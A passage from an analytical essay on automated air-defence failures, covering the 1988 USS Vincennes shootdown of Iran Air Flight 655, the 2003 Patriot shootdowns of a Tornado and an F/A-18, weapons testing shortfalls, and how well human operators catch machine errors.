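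These rules favoured firing early because the US Navy wanted to avoid losing another 37 sailors. A navy could have written them for that reason without knowing about the OODA loop.

### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already fighting when the airliner took off. Its helicopter had reported fire from Iranian speedboats. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, had pursued the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. The distances and heights below come from the ship's records.

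| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Height in feet | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military signal and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
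| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, false reports of a descent begin |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The report of an F-14 came from a misattributed IFF signal. IFF ("identification friend or foe") is a system in which aircraft identify themselves by coded radio replies. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout. The operator who identified aircraft was using a separate device that picked up replies only from a chosen area, called the "range gate". When he selected the airliner at take-off, he set the gate over Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both fighters and airliners. The symbol on his screen then moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed over the runway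 until somebody moved it by hand.

He left it there for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered with Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply could have reached the ship. The main Aegis computer never linked a Mode II signal to the airliner, but the operator had announced a possible F-14 over the internal network, and almost everyone accepted the identification. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

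The operator had also checked a list of civilian flights, but Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, so its departure didn't match the listed time. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) adds that the dark room and a difference in time zones made the list harder to use.

The airliner's pilot did not answer the warnings. The Vincennes crew sent them on two distress frequencies, one military and one civilian, but not on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used. Each ship in the Gulf had only one radio suited to civilian channels, and retuning it could take more than an hour. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress channel. Even if the pilot had heard the warnings, he might not have known they were for him, because they did not clearly identify his aircraft.

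Crews had also learned from experience to expect a fighter. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to commercial aircraft. In June, a British Airways flight obeyed a warship's order to turn and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

Crowe put the closing speed at five to six miles a minute and the time Rogers had to decide at under five minutes. The distances give a similar figure. Officers reported the supposed fighter at 32 miles, and Rogers did not want it much closer than 10, where his missiles became less reliable. At six miles a minute, those 22 miles take three minutes and 40 seconds, which matches Fogarty's estimate of the time between Rogers learning of the threat and deciding to fire. Rogers spent most of that time watching the boats. The ship was also turning hard at 30 knots to bring its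 other gun to bear, and books and equipment were falling off the consoles.

Rogers did not fire at 20 miles as he had said he would, because the ship had detected none of the radar signals an F-14 might give off. He received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who relayed information to the senior officers began to announce that it was descending, though it was still climbing. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these announcements.

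The air-defence officer beside Rogers passed the reports on. His own display would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because even without it Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft flying straight at his ship during a battle.

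### The view from USS Sides

About 18 miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft with much simpler equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, heard the Vincennes identify the aircraft as an F-14 but judged it harmless. The US Department of Defense investigation lists his reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, it gave off no fighter radar signals, and there was precedent for such a flight. Some of his operators had recognised it as a regular civilian flight, and one remembered growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

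The Sides had also locked its missile radar onto the aircraft. A fighter pilot would probably have noticed and reacted, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects a radar lock. According to Cox, the lack of reaction helped persuade Carlson that the aircraft was an airliner. The officers on the Vincennes took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility.

Both captains had the same rules of engagement, so the rules did not force Rogers to fire. Carlson had an easier decision, though, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and nobody was shooting at him. The comparison shows that the available data allowed a correct judgement, but not that Carlson's crew would have made one in Rogers's place.

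Cox writes that Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed the Aegis ship had a better picture than he did. If so, the Vincennes went without a second opinion because of the Aegis system's reputation.

### Stress, a second aircraft or an aggressive captain

Fogarty brought in Navy medical experts to explain why the crew had reported a descent that never happened. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that stress may have led the petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". He also allowed that the petty officer may simply have read out the plane's decreasing distance from the ship, which others mistook for its altitude.

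Rogers never accepted that stress was the cause. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, compares the rival accounts and quotes a passage that Rogers attributed to the medical team. According to the passage, it was "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would all misperceive the data in the same way. Five psychologists who testified to Congress in October 1988 blamed predictable failures of judgement under stress, but they had relied on the official reports.

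The five witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Crowe noted, they had not necessarily reached their conclusion independently. If one man keeps announcing a descent over a shared network, his colleagues may later remember seeing it.

Rogers proposed that the crew had been looking at another aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. Another ship soon used 4474 for an American jet far to the south-east. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) supports Rogers's account and treats stress as less important. Roberts supervised this thesis, and Rogers gave interviews for it.

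The jet's speed in Fogarty's timeline fits this theory well. The system recorded the jet at 448 knots, and crew members remembered the "attacker" flying at 445 or 450, while the airliner never exceeded about 385 before the missiles hit. But according to the same timeline, the computer dropped the jet's track about 40 seconds after an operator looked at it, probably before the false reports of a descent began. Fogarty also found no case of two aircraft sharing the airliner's number. The theory may therefore explain some of the crew's memories but not the reports that Rogers heard.

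Other critics blame Rogers for being in the fight at all. According to Cox, the Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", and Rogers had repeatedly lobbied for a more active role. That morning he took the ship well away from its assigned station, and a superior ordered him back. He turned round again when the helicopter reported gunfire, and followed the boats into Iranian waters. Cox thinks the boats had probably fired a warning burst, and says they were not attacking merchant ships at the time. The admiral who gave permission to shoot at them did not know the cruiser was in Iranian waters.

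Once the cruiser was close to the airfield and almost under the airway, Rogers had only a few minutes to decide. But it was there because he had chosen to pursue the boats. Farther away, he would have had more time, or no airliner would have been overhead.

Crowe held Iran principally responsible for starting the gun battle and then letting an airliner take off and fly into it. The tower at Bandar Abbas had warned airlines about fighting before, but did not warn Flight 655. That criticism is fair, but Cox's account of the boats makes it harder to say that Iran alone started the battle. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no punishment. Iran still regards the shootdown as a deliberate war crime.

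### What the Navy had and had not tested

In June 1983, five years before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, GAO told the Senate that the Aegis cruiser was among the weapons that the services were fielding "without fully demonstrating that they will meet performance expectations" (Conahan, 1983, *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*). The Navy had no target drone that could imitate a supersonic sea-skimming missile, so it would deploy the first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, without having shown that the ship could stop one.

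Tests against electronic warfare were also short of equipment. In 1981 the services had simulators for 14% of the known types of enemy ground-based jammer and for none of the jammers on ships or aircraft. GAO's *Better Planning and Management of Threat Simulators and Aerial Targets Is Crucial* (1983) blames the shortages on poor planning, divided organisations, weak support from managers and bad intelligence. A former head of the Navy's electronic warfare division told the auditors that the emphasis was on deploying systems before testing them. The Pentagon answered that its testing was adequate.

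DOT&E, the independent test office that Congress created later that year, did not put an end to such complaints. Chelimsky (1988), in *Weapons Testing*, GAO testimony from two months after the shootdown, covers six weapons, including the version of Aegis for a new class of destroyer. DOT&E had told Congress that the Aegis tests were more realistic than they were, and had left out unfavourable results. Across the six programmes, GAO found that testers had failed to put equipment under realistic stress in every case, and crews in five. (GAO's auditors had finished their fieldwork in March, so they were not judging with hindsight.)

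None of this predicted what went wrong on the Vincennes. A better drone would have shown whether Aegis could hit a fast missile, but not whether its crew could recognise an airliner. Neither Conahan nor Chelimsky mentioned civilian aircraft, and it is unclear whether any operational test of Aegis included them. Fogarty's recommendations suggest that including them was at least not routine. He wanted the Navy to train for crowded skies, for example by having some target drones fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes close to simulated attackers. He also observed that the Navy had designed its tools mainly to tell friendly from hostile aircraft over the open ocean.

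The crew had practised among ordinary air traffic once, in May 1988, when 17 aircraft staged an attack on the ship near a busy air base in the Philippines. But they relied mainly on Mode IV, a secure IFF signal that friendly military aircraft send, which does not help distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner. The Vincennes also missed two exercises that ships normally completed before joining the Gulf force, because it had to leave at five days' notice. Fogarty still considered the crew adequately trained, and the ship had the highest readiness ratings.

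Fogarty and Crowe both said that Aegis had performed as designed. Developmental testing checks for that, but operational testing has to include the crew, which performed much worse. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to the seat beside him and given him the additional job of talking to headquarters. The officer who coordinated air defence, and might have provided a second check, was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. As the airliner approached, he kept pressing the wrong buttons, and a colleague asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles before the sequence was complete. If the aircraft had really been an F-14, that delay might have led to deaths.

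After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe asked for more "human engineering" of the displays, so that a captain could pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between screens. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the range gate follow the selected aircraft. A trial near a busy airport, with an ordinary crew and a few late airliners, could plausibly have led to the same requests.

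The Vincennes was undertested, at least for coastal waters full of civilian aircraft, if the definition of "undertested" includes the crew. Cox writes that no Aegis cruiser had operated inside the Gulf before, and that the head of the Navy had objected to sending this one.

### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty asked the Navy to study how stress affects the crews of ships as complex as the Vincennes. Crist went further and wanted battle simulations to measure how having too much to do affects people. The Navy's best-known effort was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that began in 1990 and worked on displays and training.

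Researchers also pursued explanations other than stress. At the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway concluded that the crew confused two aircraft mainly because they lacked feedback that would have exposed the mistake. If she is right, even a calmer crew would have needed a reliable way to notice and correct the mix-up.

The simulations Crist wanted could help with either problem. Crews in a simulator don't fear for their lives, but testers can still overload them, falsely report that an aircraft is descending, and see whether anyone checks its altitude.

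### Which links the case supports

The case gives little support to the idea that doctrine was the initial cause. The pressure to fire early came from the 1987 attack on the USS Stark, warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend and the captain's duty to protect his crew. Crowe justified sending an Aegis cruiser by citing Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could reach a ship within seconds of launch. Such a short warning time is a good reason for automation, whatever the doctrine.

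These documents contain some evidence of haste in testing, but it concerns procurement. GAO cited studies describing an inherent conflict between thorough testing and the Pentagon's wish to buy weapons faster. Nobody in the documents argued for cutting the Aegis tests because crews had to decide quickly, and the gaps GAO identified did not cause the shootdown.

The case best supports the last link, the failure of operators to catch errors, although here the operators made most of the errors themselves. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his computers. But a more automatic ship might still have fired on the airliner, because a computer also needs a rule for what to do with an unidentified aircraft that flies towards the ship and doesn't answer. Under the orders in force that day, the aircraft was assumed hostile from the start, and correct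 data on its altitude would not have been enough to clear it.

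## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice reported an enemy missile where there was none, and its interceptors destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died in these cases of "fratricide", the military term for a mistaken attack on one's own side. In both cases the error began with the computers, whereas the computers on the Vincennes had tracked the airliner correctly and the crew misread the track.

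Much of the public evidence comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. A former air-defence officer, he began studying Patriot in the late 1970s and investigated the shootdowns for the Army in 2004. The Army classified its own inquiries, so he is the main source for what they found. He had warned the Army about automation years earlier, which gives him a stake in the explanation, but British investigators and a Pentagon advisory panel reached broadly similar conclusions.

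### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers run engagements. Batteries report to a battalion command post. The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and in 1988 it began upgrading the system to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies what the radar detects, but the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

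Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a small advance on Hawk, the Army's previous missile system. Automatic mode was a much bigger change. When Hawley asked an engineer at the main contractor where its logic had come from, the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to shoot down the opening salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission, its computer ran nearly the whole battle. That was reasonable for Safeguard because few friendly aircraft fly that high and a missed warhead could destroy a city.

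Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy aircraft and missiles. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. Once a crew switched it on, they also had few opportunities to influence what it did. The Army initially instructed units not to use it. By Hawley's account, Patriot had an automatic mode because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

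### What the Army concluded from 1991

That policy changed in the 1991 Gulf War because of Iraq's Scud missiles. Stopping a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for people to do them by hand, so crews switched to automatic mode. Patriot seemed to work, and the Army came home "very full of itself", as Hawley puts it. It kept using automatic mode, cut training for operators and crews, and staffed the units with less experienced people.

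The success was less certain than the Army believed. Newspapers were reporting scientists' doubts within weeks of the war, and in April 1992 the MIT physicist Theodore Postol gave a House committee visual evidence of high miss rates. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence that Patriot would not fire on friendly aircraft. Hawley heard several anecdotes of close calls from the war in which the automatic mode had misclassified or misidentified what it was tracking.

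In 1992 he put his concerns into a paper on automation in air defence and urged the developers of Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but he "got nowhere". After the 2003 shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and heard from one of the investigators that it had "predicted everything that happened".

That compliment is slightly too generous. The 1992 paper was unpublished, and the version outsiders can read, in Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), came out after the shootdowns. Hawley also admits that his profession is good at predicting what kinds of mistakes people will make with a machine, but poor at predicting when or how often. Still, he was clearly working on the problem early enough. The Army itself published his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* in 1994,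 nine years before the war.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile shot down the second of two Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the shootdown. An RAF board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

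The Tornado's pilot had just begun to descend. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, describes the descent as a combat landing, in which an aircraft stays high until it is close to the runway and then dives. This matched the flight path that Patriot's computer associated with an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew of a nearby battery, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

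The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode IV, the secure military IFF signal, before the engines started. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had probably lost power, a fault that did not always trigger a cockpit warning.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The crew also had not loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the lack of codes made the accident more likely, though the codes would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left Mode I working.

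The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad because it covered models from around the world. The board wanted a much narrower definition, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. McCarthy points out that headquarters could have given the crew narrower criteria by voice, and the crew could have typed them in.

Investigators disagree about how long the crew had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, and the Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. They may have measured from different moments. In 10 seconds, two people in a van can do little except accept or reject what the screen shows. The crew could have waited if they had a minute, and the board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been frightening, since a real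 anti-radiation missile would have been about to hit their radar. McCarthy thought even a minute was probably too short to consult headquarters over the relay.

Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that there was no single cause.

A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar, the Associated Press reported. Nobody was hurt.

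### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April he was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when Patriot missiles shot him down near Karbala.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired, so units put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. A computer could still choose a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

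In Hawley's account, radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was running the battle from the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that carries its own seeker and destroys a target by hitting it. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the seeker found White's aircraft.

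The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from US Central Command. A battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the troops the battery was protecting. The operators grew "increasingly confident" with each report, and the command post then ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the military did not say which.

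The two accounts may describe the same order, since telling a battery in automatic mode to ready its launchers amounted to telling it to fire. They are harder to reconcile on whether the reported missile was a false track or a misread aircraft, but in both, people acted on a false report. The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same error for the same reason.

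The standby rule was a sensible response to the Tornado shootdown, but commanders introduced it in the middle of a war, less than two weeks before White's death. The rule relied on the standby setting to keep the launcher from firing, so a routine order to take the launcher off standby could launch a missile. Rehearsing the rule once with a false track might well have revealed the problem.

The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided not to punish anyone. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in war, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask for permission. By luck,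 Patriot wasn't needed to stop any more missiles.

### What the Army knew beforehand

After the shootdowns, Hawley reviewed about 20 years of Patriot test reports. A series of operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Engineers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but no test had checked whether they could.

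Patriot's developers relied on the crews to catch the computer's errors, but the crews' training made this unlikely. Hawley writes that Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Ministry of Defence had described the crews' training in nearly the same words three years earlier. The Army's inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

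Psychologists call such overreliance on a machine automation bias and have studied it in many experiments. It is worse when the machine rarely makes mistakes. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley also blames his own profession, human factors. As Patriot became more automatic, the operators' work changed from running the system to supervising it, but the Army's human factors specialists kept checking controls and displays and handing out questionnaires. When tests did reveal crew problems, officials usually called them isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were not fixed. Researchers had widely discussed the Vincennes incident, but Hawley found no mention of it in the specialists' Patriot documents.

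The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a similar history. The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that its Mode IV had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The board's members were "puzzled" that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it properly.

By 2003, Patriot was still undertested, even though it had been in service for 19 years and had gone through many tests. The tests had shown that the computer made dangerous mistakes, but had produced no evidence that the crew could correct them.

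### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

A very accurate system can still give mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile.

Suppose that Patriot recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. The number of false alarms is then

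41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4

Adding the nine real missiles gives 13 alarms, 4 of them caused by friendly aircraft. A crew that trusts every alarm will therefore fire at its own side about 31% of the time, even though the computer classifies 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

The result depends heavily on the war. The table below keeps the error rate at 1 in 10,000 and changes only the traffic.

| Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are friendly |
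|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 41,000 | 90 | 4.1 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

The last row is closer to the war Safeguard's designers had in mind. A crew facing 1,000 missiles would be right to trust the computer, and might die if they stopped to check. Trusting the computer without checking was dangerous over Iraq, even though the software was no worse there.

For friendly aircraft to cause just 1 in 100 alarms in the Iraqi case, Patriot could misclassify only about one sortie in 450,000. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 1.35 million trials without an error, or 37 years at 100 trials a day. No operational test could run that many. That limit is a good reason to give crews a second way to check an alarm, but it doesn't excuse the Army, because far smaller tests had already found the fault.

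Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000, but the real error rate is hard to estimate because many of those flights never went near a Patriot and others passed several. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot units in the region and estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With so many chances, even a very unlikely failure could be expected.

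Hawley and the Army more often cite another figure, a fratricide rate of 18%. American units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90, and Patriot had stopped them all and still shot down the same two aircraft, the rate would have been 2% without any improvement in the software or the crews.

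Aircraft in crowded skies are still at risk from friendly forces. In *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Toropin (2026) lists three recent incidents but doesn't link any of them to Patriot. A US cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 in early December 2026.

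### Three shortfalls, and a success

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls, including the unreliable IFF and the lack of a shared air picture. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not have the links and software to routinely exchange data and agree on what they were tracking, though the board wrote that people tend to assume they do. A battery could be "very much alone". The one that shot down the Tornado had a radio relay instead of a shared picture. Six years earlier, Vice Admiral Cebrowski had promised Congress that forces with such a picture would make faster and better decisions.

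The third shortfall was the way the Army operated Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to Iraq. The board wanted operators to have more control. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and training that included "unbriefed surprises".

The same board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, which made them easier to hit. But fear of chemical warheads meant that crews had to intercept them at high altitude and protect wide areas, which was harder.

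Nobody knows how many people those nine missiles would have killed, but one landing on a crowded camp could have killed far more than the three aircrew who died in the shootdowns. Many commanders would have accepted the shootdowns if there had been no other way to stop the missiles.

The Tornado shootdown, at least, was avoidable. Patriot's computer mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and a tighter definition of that threat would not have made the system any worse at stopping ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the automatic mode that fired at it was meant to stop ballistic missiles. Requiring a person to confirm each shot takes seconds, and in a heavier attack that delay could let a missile through. But even a commander who wanted automatic fire would not have wanted an order to trigger a launch that the officer giving it did not intend.

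### The fixes, and the test that followed

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that this work was under way.

The US Army replaced the standby rule with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, an operator has to consent to each engagement, which puts a person back in the loop. The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

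The Army also planned a new command post for each battalion, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. More people with more screens can share more information, but it may be wrong. The crew of the Vincennes had such a centre and still passed on a false report.

A major software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults behind the shootdowns. The Army prepared a unit to test it between autumn 2005 and summer 2006. Hawley, whose team helped evaluate the test, saw the soldiers complete their scheduled training without reaching the required standard. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent". Planners rewrote some events to match what the crews could do, which made the test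 easier to finish but less informative.

The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided, but Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, with a promise to fix the problems later. By his account, the officials who asked for the release gave their customary assurance that all was well, and passed over most of what the test had revealed about crews and training. The Army had already seen similar errors kill three people and then recur in a test.

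The Army's rules made this easier. When a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager must submit a "get well" plan, and the independent evaluator monitors whether the work gets done. When a test reveals that crews are badly trained, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible for training but cannot require them to respond. Patriot's worst problem was how the crew and the computer worked together, and much of the remedy was training.

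Similar problems appeared in later tests. According to Armed Forces Journal, J. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, said that Patriot had grown so complex that it needed more expertise than Army training provided. Hawley's team helped to run a trial course in which soldiers practised difficult cases under expert instructors. The course went well, but the Army adopted the equipment and largely ignored the teaching method. Soldiers also kept changing jobs before they became proficient. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

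### Doctrine, training or identification equipment?

The IFF failure is the simplest explanation for the Tornado shootdown, but it is incomplete. The British board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have saved the aircraft by preventing the computer from classifying it as a missile. But IFF was known to be unreliable, and a procedure is bad if a radio losing power is enough to get a friendly crew killed. IFF explains even less about the F/A-18, because no transponder could have replied if Hawley is right that the computer was tracking something that did not exist.

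Training was a factor in both cases. Crews who had practised with false alarms might have waited a little longer before firing over Kuwait, or considered what "ready" would do near Karbala. But the crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked a data link, which better training could not have fixed, and Hawley himself now doubts whether any amount of training can make people reliably supervise a nearly autonomous weapon.

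Doctrine is harder to separate from training, because the crews were trained largely in Patriot's firing doctrine, which was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The doctrine and the training were probably the main cause of the two shootdowns taken together. Without them, crews faced with a broken transponder or a false track would more often have asked questions instead of firing.

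The evidence that a general belief in fast decision contributed to the shootdowns is weaker. Much of the need for speed came from the threat of ballistic missiles, and Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, an earlier missile defense system. The Army's trust in Patriot came largely from the 1991 Gulf War. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board nor the British inquiry traces the crews' habits to Boyd or to network-centric warfare. The best evidence that the Army valued speed for its own sake is the British estimate that the crew had a minute to decide whether to fire. If that is right, the crew fired early, as the Army had trained them to do, when waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.

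There is less evidence that a wish for speed in battle weakened the testing. Hawley blames programme offices that judged themselves mainly by schedule and funding and rarely had time or money to redesign or retest. Those pressures also affect weapons that do not depend on fast decisions. The Army did run the relevant tests on Patriot, both before and after 2003, but released the system without fixing the problems the tests had found.

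## How far a human operator can make up for missing tests

Officials who want to field a lightly tested system can answer objections by promising that a person will supervise it and stop its mistakes before they do harm. The US Army reasoned this way when it left Patriot's crews to deal with the system's misclassification fault. The Pentagon makes a milder version of this assumption in Directive 3000.09, which exempts a weapon from senior review if an operator selects its targets.

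The safety an operator adds depends on the share of the machine's errors he catches. If a machine errs ten times in 10,000 cases, an operator who catches 90% of the errors lets one through, while a hurried operator who catches only 30% lets seven through.

With the hurried operator, the overall error rate returns to one in 10,000 only if the machine itself errs no more than once in 7,000 cases. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 21,000 trials without an error, instead of 3,000. So a force that speeds up its decisions needs more testing than before, unless its operators catch errors just as well in a hurry.

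### Noticing, understanding and intervening

To stop an error, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and intervene in time. Failing at any step lets the error through, so the chance of stopping it is the three success rates multiplied together. An operator who succeeds at each step 97% of the time stops about 91% of errors, but one who succeeds 67% of the time stops only about 30%.

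People are bad at noticing things on a screen where little happens. After the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley and colleagues reviewed the research for the Army and cited studies in which even highly motivated operators struggled to pay attention to such a display for more than about half an hour. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can fill one in without thinking about what they write.

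Operators become less watchful as a machine becomes more reliable. If it handles 50 cases a day and errs once in 1,000, its operator sees an error about every 20 days and learns to trust it in between. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for the Washington research centre CSET, gives an example from driving. In 2016, Tesla's president at the time tested the company's Autopilot and admitted that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

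An operator can't understand an error without knowing what the machine should be doing. Automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall, failed to recognise it amid a flurry of alerts, and crashed.

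The accident also raised the question of whether automation had eroded the pilots' skills. Operators who rarely control a system by hand get worse at it and take longer to step in when something goes wrong. Crews that seldom need to talk to each other also lose the habit of working together. Hawley and colleagues recommend regular simulator sessions and cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of people who once did the work by hand, and whose successors may never have learned to do it.

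### What happens as the decision window shrinks

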